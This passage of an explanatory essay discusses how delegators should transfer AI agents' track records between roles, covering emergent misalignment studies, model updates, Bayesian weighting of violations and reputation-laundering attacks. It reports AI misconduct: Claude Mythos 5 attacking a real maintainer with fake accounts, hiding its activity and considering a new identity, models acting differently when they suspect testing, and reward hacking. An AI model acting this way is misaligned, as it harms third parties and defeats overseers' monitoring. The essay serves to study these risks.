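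The drawback is that every update shortens the usable record. If Agent A's operator had changed its model after the 160th review, only the last 40 would describe the current configuration. With 38 of those correct, its reviewing score would be 39/42, or about 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.016. Immediately after another update, the score would return to 1/2.

A complete reset is too severe if most updates change little. The company can treat the old and new configurations like two related roles and discount the old results by the same method, using the typical change in success rate per update as the gap. Agent A's 200 reviews would then be worth approximately this many reviews by the new configuration:

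| Typical change per update | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 141 | 109 |
| 3 points | 42 | 23 |
| 10 points | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The last column assumes that the effects of the two updates are independent. Long records lose the most, because an update removes the precision they seem to have. After a 3-point update, Agent B's five database jobs would still count as about 4.9 jobs, since luck in five jobs already creates far more uncertainty than the update does.

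The change of role matters more to the company's choice than a routine update does. With a typical gap of 10 points between the roles, a 3-point update only lowers the value of Agent A's reviews from 4.6 database jobs to 4.3.

A record for the base model would grow much faster, because many agents share the same base model. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents relied on just three model families. But such a record can't distinguish two agents that run on the same model, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the order of models on a benchmark. Recording more tasks doesn't solve this, since in the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by no more than about 0.10.

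The operator or developer is the most stable of the three and the easiest to sanction. Its record can show whether it tests updates, discloses failures and compensates customers. That record is a weaker guide to competence in a particular role, because an operator that builds excellent code reviewers may never have built a database administrator.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats an agent's identity as an explicit contract with a version history, so the identity can survive an authorised change. A delegator could then keep the operator's history under one name while giving less weight to results from earlier versions of the agent.

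### Limits and monitoring in place of reputation

Hu and colleagues propose three mechanisms instead of reputation. The first ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. The second checks the agent's actions against a declared specification as it works, and the third automatically restricts or stops the agent if it deviates. For the database, such a system could block any unapproved command to delete a table and suspend an agent that kept trying.

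These controls would protect the company whichever agent it hired, but they can't make an agent competent. An administrator that obeys every limit may still write slow queries or make backups that don't restore. The company would still have to choose between Agents A and B, and past results would help.

The proposal also allows some reputation, since a reputation that resets after a change must exist between changes. Hu and colleagues discuss RepuNet, an experimental reputation system for AI agents, and attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. Their argument is therefore much stronger against permanent scores attached to names in open markets than against a record for a known configuration.

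They do not specify which changes should trigger a reset. An agent's memory may change with every job, so a strict rule could erase Agent A's record after each review. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a narrower rule that suspends an agent when its model version changes, until it passes validation again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers run automatic checks before adopting a model update, but notes that providers can change a hosted model without changing its version or address. A rule that covered only model versions would have missed all three changes that made Claude Code worse.

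## Whether good and bad conduct carry over between roles

Even if the company knows exactly which configuration earned each agent's record, it still has to work out how the agent will behave in a new role, since a skilled administrator that ignores its permissions could do more damage than a mediocre one that respects them. Evidence on AI systems suggests that bad conduct in one task can spread to many others, but good conduct in one setting often fails to carry over to the next. Integrity therefore seems less general in AI agents than Mayer and colleagues take it to be in people, and the company can't assume that an honest reviewer will be an honest administrator, whether or not its skill transfers.

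### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-known evidence that bad conduct spreads comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that extends work the team first released in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by an answer that contained a security hole and no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time when it got similar requests.

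The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated how harmful each answer was. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20 percent of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a killer to a user who had had enough of their husband. Training on a narrow bad task had produced bad conduct in areas the training did not cover. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, since researchers use "emergent" for unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable language models.

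Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out why models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone wasn't responsible. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but didn't show the same broad misconduct. The third comparison used the same insecure code, but the user asked for security holes, for instance to teach a class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent that the training answers seem to express, since giving someone a security hole looks malicious when they asked for working code but not when they asked for the hole to teach with.

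Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on different material. Betley and colleagues describe one study that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Another study started from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole in how training scores its work, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. This case is closer to ordinary AI development, because training can reward such shortcuts by accident. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises readily.

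A delegator would benefit most from knowing whether different kinds of misconduct share a cause inside the model, because a violation in one role would then be evidence about the others. Some findings suggest a shared cause. In one of the studies that Betley and colleagues review, training on insecure code strengthened a pattern of internal activity that the researchers called a "toxic persona", and the same pattern then became active on questions unrelated to code. Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a pattern from one model to suppress misconduct in another. But as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out, similar patterns of activity don't establish that the same components of the network produce them.

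### Limits on the spread

Bad conduct spreads more readily to tasks that resemble the one where the model learned it. Betley and colleagues showed this with a second training set, made up only of number sequences. A model told to be evil had generated the sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. It gave the most misaligned answers when the questions followed the format of the training data. The models trained on insecure code all gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of a Python program, including some that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation.

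This gives the company some reason to think that misconduct in code review is better evidence about database work than about answering customers' emails, since the first two both involve code. It's also a reason to distrust a clean result from a casual conversation. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Such triggers can also arise unintentionally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it in place but hidden until something in the context sets it off.

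The size of the effect varies with the model and the training data. It was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, a stronger model from 2025. In one study, the misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the training examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but doubts that the effect is robust. A handful of good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, though most of that apparent reversal came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push a model into misalignment and back repeatedly. They suggest that some of the reported misalignment comes from quirks in the training data and the tests. These results count against treating an agent's conduct as a fixed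 trait, and they are another reason to check conduct again after the operator changes the model.

A bigger limitation for a delegator is that these researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples and then mostly asked them questions. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practical use. The experiments show that bad conduct can spread, but the company can't use them to estimate how often an agent that breaks a rule in one job would break rules in another.

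Misconduct can also spread without any training. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful examples in a model's prompt can have a similar effect on its answers to unrelated questions. The same harmful text changes the model's conduct more when it is framed as an example to continue than as a document to consult. If an operator keeps Agent A's memory when moving it from reviewer to administrator, a log of the shortcuts it took as a reviewer might serve as examples for its new role.

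### Recognising harm and causing it anyway

The clearest evidence that good conduct in one role may not carry over to another comes from an accident in testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to someone else's software project and created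 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During that run, the model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest misunderstanding, the incident is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run from just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet connection. They started the model from a summary of its earlier work, edited to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly what it was doing.

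After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack, because more information corrected the model's answers but not its actions.

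Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and actions was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they can't confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained it. If they are right, Agent A could reliably reject a dangerous command in a programmer's code and still run the same command when it needed to finish a job as a database administrator. Reviewing code amounts to answering a question, because the agent only has to judge whether someone else's command is safe,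 while database administration is a long task.

Long tasks also create pressure that reviews mostly don't. A reviewer can always finish by giving a verdict, but an administrator may find every permitted route blocked. Mythos 5 got stuck on its exercise before it turned to the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of this, though many human programmers keep one.

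All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and AISI doesn't claim that it extends to other work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, which also happened in cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected its models to the open internet. When Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for possible internet access, it found no other case as severe. An ordinary database job may never create the conditions for such an attack. But the gap between a model's answers and its actions still shows that an agent's good answers to questions about harm can't replace evidence of how it acts.

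### Two clean records with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons that models gave for stopping short of it:

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason given for stopping short |
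|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record on this measure. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might not keep that record in a role with fewer obstacles, as when a reviewer becomes an administrator. A reviewer without permission to delete data will never delete any, even if it cares little about the rule, so its clean record is not evidence of restraint.

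Some of the other clean records are hard to interpret because the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or mainly when they think someone is testing them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent may exaggerate what it would do on a real network.

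### Why one violation outweighs many clean reviews

So a delegator should weigh a violation and a clean record differently, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that 5 percent of agents are unsound, meaning that they are prone to deceive or to break the limits set for them. Unsound agents misbehave in 1 percent of code reviews and sound agents in 0.01 percent. These numbers are invented, like Agents A and B. Each new observation changes the odds that an agent is unsound:

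$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{chance of the observation if unsound}}{\text{chance of the observation if sound}}$$

The odds that the agent is unsound start at 5 to 95. A violation is 100 times as likely from an unsound agent as from a sound one, so it multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability of unsoundness from 5 to 84 percent. A clean review multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9999, which lowers them by about 1 percent. After 200 clean reviews, the probability falls to 0.7 percent, and a first violation at that point would raise it to 42 percent. Canceling one violation takes about 460 clean reviews.

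This makes 200 clean reviews look quite reassuring. But it relies on unsound agents misbehaving as reviewers. If they misbehave only when they have the power to change data, sound and unsound agents produce the same reviews, and the probability stays at 5 percent after 200 reviews or 20,000. The truth could easily lie in between, with some faults appearing in both roles and others only at the database:

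| Share of unsound agents that also misbehave as reviewers | Probability of unsoundness after 200 clean reviews | After one violation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 84% |
| Half | 2.9% | 73% |
| One in ten | 4.6% | 36% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the violation keeps most of its weight as evidence, but the clean reviews lose most of theirs because an agent whose fault appears only at the database would also have a clean record. Even an endless series of clean reviews couldn't bring the probability below about 2.6 percent. The reviews would be even weaker evidence if the agent behaved well on purpose to build a record.

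People tend to give more weight to successes when they judge each other's skill, and to failures when they judge honesty. One brilliant performance is usually enough to show that a musician has talent, even if a bad one follows, because a poor musician can't play brilliantly at will. But a dishonest cashier can behave honestly on most days, so a single theft is stronger evidence about a cashier's honesty than years of correct tills.

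Agent A's record covers only verdicts, so it doesn't yet contain 200 clean reviews in this sense. Someone would have to examine what the agent did during each review. If that check caught only one violation in ten, 200 apparently clean reviews would lower the probability of unsoundness only from 5 to 4.1 percent. A violation that the check did catch would still raise it to 84 percent, because the check would miss the same share of violations by sound and unsound agents.

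Monitoring could plausibly miss most violations. Järviniemi and colleagues write that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Agent B has the advantage of direct evidence of its competence, but that evidence reveals almost nothing about its conduct. If unsound agents misbehave in 1 percent of database jobs, five clean jobs lower the probability that Agent B is unsound from 5 to 4.8 percent. The company therefore has little basis for preferring either agent for its conduct, and it would learn more from one well-recorded violation than from all the evidence it has now.

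The result depends on the assumed share of unsound agents. If only 1 percent were unsound, a single violation would raise the probability to about 50 percent instead of 84. The calculation also treats every review as an independent test, though 200 similar reviews by the same model probably provide less information than 200 varied ones. It sorts agents into two kinds, but the range from 0 to 60 percent in AISI's exercises suggests that real models differ by degree. Most importantly for transfer, it assumes that any agent that misbehaves in reviews would also misbehave at the database. Some faults may be specific to reviewing, and a violation caused by one of them shouldn't count against the agent in other roles.

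### When a violation should not transfer

Some apparent violations also have nothing to do with the agent's soundness. An operator might tell a reviewing agent to "clean up the test files", meaning tidy them, and the agent might delete them. Or a supposedly read-only tool might alter files because of a bug. Either could happen to a sound agent. If such accidents produce a false report in 0.1 percent of reviews, for sound and unsound agents alike, a reported violation raises the probability of unsoundness to about 34 percent instead of 84. Even a low rate of false reports has this effect because real violations by sound agents are so rare.

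Before counting a violation against an agent in another role, a delegator should find out why it happened, relying on the record of what the agent did rather than on the agent's own explanation. Mythos 5 gave many reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and most proved unfounded when examined. An agent that misreads an instruction and reports the deleted files straight away has probably made an honest mistake. That explanation is much less likely if the agent hid the deletion or got around a block to carry it out, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to behave differently in the new role.

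The context of an act matters too. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code had no broad effect on the model when the users in the training examples had asked for such code. A reviewer that writes an exploit because a security team asked for a demonstration has done its job, but a record that listed only "wrote malicious code" would make this look like a serious violation.

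With software, a delegator can also rerun the situation with the suspected cause removed, as AISI did. The company could correct the ambiguous instruction or repair the tool, then start the agent from the same point 25 times. If the misconduct disappears, the instruction or the tool probably caused it, and the company can leave the episode out when it judges the agent for the database. If the agent keeps misbehaving, the cause is probably the agent itself, and perhaps its model, so the company should also look into other agents that run on the same model, including those with clean records.

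Good behaviour by the agent in a replay is weaker evidence, because some models can now tell when their conduct is being tested. The company can't rule out that the agent would repeat the violation on the live database.

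## Reputation earned in an easy role and used in another

An operator who knows how delegators use past results can choose its agent's jobs to produce the record it wants, whereas the company has so far assumed that its candidates took whatever work they were offered. *Reputation laundering* means earning a good record in an easy role to be trusted in another.

Any rule that lets evidence transfer between roles gives operators a way to buy trust in a harder role with work in an easier one. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct code review costs an operator $1 and a correct database job costs $50. At a borrowing weight of 0.1, ten reviews count as one database job, so the operator can get the same credit for $10. At a weight of 0.01, the reviews would cost $100, and an operator with a good database agent would do better to let it work on databases. An operator whose agent can't do database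 work might still pay the $100, since it has no honest way to get the record.

Operators can still exploit the correlation between the roles after it has been measured, because the measurement comes from agents whose operators had no reason to exploit it. An operator who builds an agent purely to pass code reviews has deliberately made one that doesn't fit the correlation.

If an agent has a separate record for each role, the reputation it earns from reviews doesn't count when it works on the database. But it can still earn a reputation on easy tasks and use it to get harder ones within the same role. In the design by Chishti and colleagues, an agent can build a security record through lower-stakes audits, so an operator could pick the easiest of these before bidding for a dangerous one.

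### A note-taking agent captures the phone tasks

Xia and Wang tested how much damage laundering could do to their own method of partial transfer. They took the published results of the 14 AppWorld agents and added invented attackers with excellent records in note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. They ran no models and attacked no real marketplace. The delegator used a borrowing weight of 0.1, which had done well in their earlier simulation.

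They chose note-taking and phone tasks to make the test fair to the defender. They first considered using note-taking to capture payment tasks, but choosing agents by skill gained only 0.02 there, so a sensible platform might not have done it. For phone tasks, the gain was 0.19. Honest agents' scores in note-taking and phone tasks also correlated at 0.861, so borrowing reputation between them looked well justified.

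| Attacker | Record it brings | Does it capture the phone tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer | 24 perfect note tasks under one name | Yes |
| Whitewasher | 8 note tasks under a new name, after abandoning one with a bad history | Yes |
| Many identities | 24 note tasks divided among up to six names | Yes |
| Sleeper | 24 note tasks and some real attempts at phone tasks | No |

When an attacker succeeded, regret on the phone tasks rose from 0 to 0.94, which is about the worst possible. The attacker scores 0 on these tasks, so the delegator loses everything the best honest agent would have achieved.

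The attack also corrupted the test Xia and Wang use to decide whether choosing by skill is worthwhile. The test compares the best agent for the skill with the best single agent overall. The launderer has done only note tasks, all perfectly, so its overall score is 1 and it looks like the best single agent in the pool. Including it lowered the apparent gain from choosing by skill from 0.19 to −0.06. A platform that relied on this figure would go back to one overall score for every agent, and would then choose the launderer for every kind of task.

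### Why one job is enough

The launderer's 24 note tasks were 23 more than it needed. As with Agent A's reviews, the borrowing weight cancels out when an agent has no direct evidence, and the number of jobs cancels with it. If the agent has done $n_e$ jobs in the easy role with success rate $s_e$, and $w$ is the borrowing weight, then

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{w\,n_e s_e}{w\,n_e}=s_e$$

The estimate for the target role is the success rate in the easy one. A single correct note task gives an estimate of 1, which no honest agent with a failure on its record can match. An attacker that sometimes makes mistakes should stop doing note tasks after its first success, because one success out of one gives a higher estimate than 190 out of 200.

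This explains why most of the defences failed. Limiting how many note tasks count can't help when one is enough, and lowering the weight doesn't help unless it goes to 0. In the experiment the attack worked at every weight from 0.05 upward, and 0.05 was probably just the smallest positive weight that Xia and Wang tried. Capping the borrowed contribution also had no effect on the damage.

The adaptive method, which sets the weight from the measured correlation, failed for a different reason. It had protected the delegator when two skills were unrelated, but skill at note-taking and skill at phone tasks are correlated among honest agents. The method therefore gave reputation in one task heavy weight in the other, which benefited the attacker.

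Another defence flagged every agent that had a perfect record in the easy skill and no record in the target skill. It caught all the attackers without a false alarm, but the platform kept sending them work because it didn't act on the flags. The perfect accuracy would be hard to repeat in a real market, where a good newcomer can have the same record. Signed records wouldn't help much either, since the note-taking results can be genuine and the delegator's mistake is to treat them as evidence of the target skill.

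### Requiring direct evidence

The defence that worked, a *direct-evidence rule*, barred borrowing for any agent with no results of its own in the target role. It reduced the launderer's and the whitewasher's effect from 0.94 to 0 and left the honest gain of 0.19 unchanged.

Borrowing helped most in Xia and Wang's simulation when every agent had exactly one result per skill, and a rule that requires one direct result keeps all of that benefit. The rule does hold back agents with no direct results. Agent A would have to attempt a database job before its 200 reviews counted for anything, though it could do so on a copy of the database.

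But the rule asks only whether an agent has tried the work. An attacker can attempt one phone task, fail it, and then borrow like anyone else. With $f$ failures in the target role and a perfect easy record, its estimate is

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{w\,n_e}{f+w\,n_e}$$

Xia and Wang found that after one planted failure, the attacker needed 64 note tasks to capture the phone tasks again. The formula gives 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86, for that record. After two, four or eight planted failures, no number of note tasks up to 64 was enough for the attack to succeed.

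The paper describes this as demanding a lot of the attacker, which seems too optimistic. The tests stopped at 64 note tasks, but by the same formula an attacker with two failures and 128 note tasks would have an estimate of 12.8/14.8, again about 0.86. An attacker can therefore offset each further failure with another 64 note tasks, and an agent could probably finish that many short tasks in a few hours.

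An attacker also needs more easy jobs when the competition is stronger. Overtaking a rival with an estimate of $b$ takes more than $fb/(w(1-b))$ of them. At a weight of 0.1, that is 40 per failure against a rival at 0.8 and 190 against one at 0.95. Xia and Wang likewise observe that the rule protects best where the honest agents are strong. It protects least in a new role where nobody has done well yet, which is where a delegator has the most reason to borrow evidence.

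An attacker that can choose its first job in the new role can pick an easy one, succeed, and keep its perfect estimate.

### Agent A fails three times

Agent A may be perfectly honest, but its long reviewing record shows how little one attempt proves. Suppose it tries database work and fails every time. At a weight of 0.1, its estimates after one, two and three failures are

$$\frac{19}{21}\approx0.905,\qquad\frac{19}{22}\approx0.864,\qquad\frac{19}{23}\approx0.826$$

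Agent B's estimate at the same weight is 0.827, so Agent A would still get the job after two failures and no successes. After a third failure, Agent A's estimate would be about 0.001 lower than Agent B's, and another two correct code reviews would make it higher again.

The direct-evidence rule is weak here because 200 reviews count as 20 database jobs, and one real job makes little difference to 20 borrowed ones. Two changes to the formula might help. One is a *prior*, here the imaginary success and failure with which the beta formula starts every agent. The other is a cap on the total borrowed evidence, for example at the equivalent of five database jobs. That is close to the 4.6 jobs that Agent A's reviews are worth if success rates in the two roles typically differ by ten points. Neither Xia and Wang nor anyone else has tested this combination on agents, so the figures below are only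 illustrative calculations:

| Agent A's failed attempts | Formula alone | With a prior | With a prior and a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| *Agent B, for comparison* | 0.827 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The prior stops an attack that relies on a single job. An unknown agent with one correct review would score 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and would need about 25 perfect reviews to pass Agent B. But the prior doesn't stop an attack that relies on a long record. With the prior, Agent A even takes one more failure to fall below Agent B, because the prior lowers Agent B's score more, as Agent B has less evidence.

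The cap solves the problem of the long record, since one failed attempt is now enough to put Agent A behind. But it must be combined with either the prior or the direct-evidence rule. When an agent has no direct results and no prior, borrowed evidence is the only evidence, however little there is, which is why capping failed in the experiment.

Even with the combination, an attacker with a perfect reviewing record could reach 6/7, or about 0.86, without doing any database work. That is higher than Agent B's score but lower than that of an administrator with 45 successes in 50 jobs, who scores 0.885 on those jobs alone.

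A robust prior, which allows for the possibility that the reviews are irrelevant, reacts faster. If the company initially gives Agent A's reviews a 50 percent chance of being relevant, one failed database job cuts that chance to about 10 percent and lowers the agent's score from 0.72 to 0.39. For a company worried about laundering, this faster reaction may be more useful than the cap, although it would also sharply lower a good agent's score after one unlucky job.

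### Fresh names, many names and patient sellers

Laundering is related to older attacks on reputation. The simplest is to drop a name with a bad history and start again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive when new names are easy to get, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. A direct-evidence rule puts agents that change roles in a similar position to these newcomers.

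In a *Sybil attack*, one party controls many accounts, often so that they can praise one another. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can rule this out. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so an attacker can copy the whole network with fake accounts, and the copy will receive the same scores as the original. Functions that measure reputation from a particular participant's point of view can resist such attacks under certain conditions.

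Fake praise is useless when a program checks the results, as it does in AppWorld. Dividing the note tasks among several names also gained the attacker nothing. But many names could help an attacker get past the direct-evidence rule. Suppose an agent gets 30 percent of database jobs right. If its operator registers it under ten names and has each attempt one job, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. The operator can then discard the others and offer the company an agent with a perfect but very short database record. To detect this, a delegator would need to know that all ten names belong to one operator.

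In the third old attack, a seller ships a hundred cheap phone cases, collects good ratings, then takes payment for an expensive laptop and disappears. *Tempting the Agent* includes the underlying problem in its economic model, where a better reputation leads others to entrust more business to an agent and so increases what it could take in a single betrayal.

### Trust built up before an attack

The best-documented case of this patience in software involved a human attacker, or perhaps a group. For years, one volunteer did almost all the maintenance of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reconstructs this first stage from public messages and calls it "Building Trust". In 2022, other accounts complained about slow releases and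 pressured the maintainer, and by that December Jia Tan was accepting changes into the project alone.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces the rest from 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages. Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the project's maintenance in 2023. In early 2024 the account added a backdoor that could have let the account's owner into many Linux servers. The hidden code was in what looked like a test file, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the release packages, which maintainers prepare by hand. A Microsoft developer discovered the backdoor in March 2024, partly by luck, after noticing that logins were using too much processing power.

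Jia Tan had moved from a role in which someone else checked each contribution to one with the power to publish releases, much as Agent A moved from reviewing to the database. Yet a direct-evidence rule would not have stopped the attack, because Jia Tan had done a year of real maintenance work. The record also accurately reflected Jia Tan's competence. In Xia and Wang's experiment, the attacker can't do the target task, so a single honest evaluation of its work exposes it. But an attacker that can do the work well and is waiting for a better opportunity will pass any test of skill.

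Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell honest help from preparation for an attack. Another account contributed a feature that the backdoor later needed, then became inactive. Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether the feature was part of the plan or a genuine improvement.

AI agents have begun to collect records of this kind. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that an agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and submitted 103 proposed code changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several of the changes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database project PouchDB, citing its accepted changes elsewhere and offering to contribute. Lawson works for the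 security company Socket, which called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could enable attacks like the one on XZ Utils.

That warning is about what could happen next. Socket sells protection against such attacks, and the agent was also looking for paid work, as a human freelancer might. Using good work in one project to get work in another is the ordinary purpose of a reputation. The speed is new, however, because Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, while an agent can approach dozens in a fortnight. The need for patience, which once limited such attacks, has therefore probably fallen a great deal.

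Some people take credit for work they didn't do. In a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2024), Ben Cotton described how this can happen in projects that accept changes elsewhere and only copy the results to GitHub. Someone finds a change that the project has accepted but not yet copied, and submits it on GitHub under their own name. When the project copies the change to GitHub, it appears to have accepted that person's contribution.

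In the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real project, but did not build a track record first. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that after someone publicly challenged its malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. Gooding (2026), in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges*, reports that GPT-6 Astra also tried to plant malicious code through fake GitHub accounts in later simulations, but those projects and their maintainers were not real.

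In the real incident, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same evaluation found and used them. If those accounts had carried a good reputation, each new agent would have inherited it without earning it.

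## How people and AI delegators extend trust across tasks

Few delegators calculate how far a record should transfer. A manager at the company would more likely read the two agents' records, form an impression and choose. An AI delegator without a borrowing weight must also use judgement. Experiments suggest that people extend trust mainly between tasks they see as similar. This is sensible, but it can lead them to trust an AI system with a task it fails at because the task looks much like one it does well.

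### Robots that change tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) reports an early experiment on how people extend trust across tasks. The researchers recruited 32 people around a university campus and showed them a real robot that picked up household objects and navigated a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality that parked and dealt with traffic. For each machine, participants sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted it to do three of them. They then watched it perform two other tasks and either succeed at both or fail at both, and rated the same three again.

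After the household demonstrations, trust in a task of the same category differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task in the other category. Some trust still transferred between categories, because a demonstration also changed ratings in the other category, though by less. Scores on a questionnaire about general trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstration, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in the other category. A single number therefore describes a person's trust in a robot poorly once the robot changes tasks.

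Trust gained from a success carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. After a successful drive, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 1.25 points, and trust in a harder task by 2.43. The paper draws the same conclusion for household tasks, but the averages it reports for them show the opposite, so the driving result is safer to rely on. Failure seemed to lower trust more in harder tasks than in easier ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

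To describe these patterns, Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function that takes a task and returns a number between 0 and 1. One version of their model places every task on a map, based on the words that describe it, and learns from people's ratings which tasks belong close together. If $d$ is the distance between two tasks on the map, then

$$\text{strength of the link between the tasks}=e^{-d^2}$$

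The link between two tasks is 1 if they are identical, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Each success or failure that a person sees raises or lowers their trust across all tasks on the map, most strongly for those near the observed task. The link resembles a borrowing weight, but it is estimated from changes in people's trust. The model therefore predicts what people will believe about a robot, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

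The link is equally strong in both directions, so it can't explain why success on one task raises trust more for simpler tasks than for harder ones. The more accurate versions therefore start with imaginary past observations that make some tasks look harder, much as the beta formula starts with an imaginary success and failure. On household tasks not seen in training, the best version's predictions differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.195 for a model with one overall level of trust.

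The map depends on how tasks are worded, which can lead to bad predictions. In one example, the robot had moved around obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon. The model predicted sensible levels of human trust in the robot for going to the table (0.86) and picking up a banana (0.61), but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

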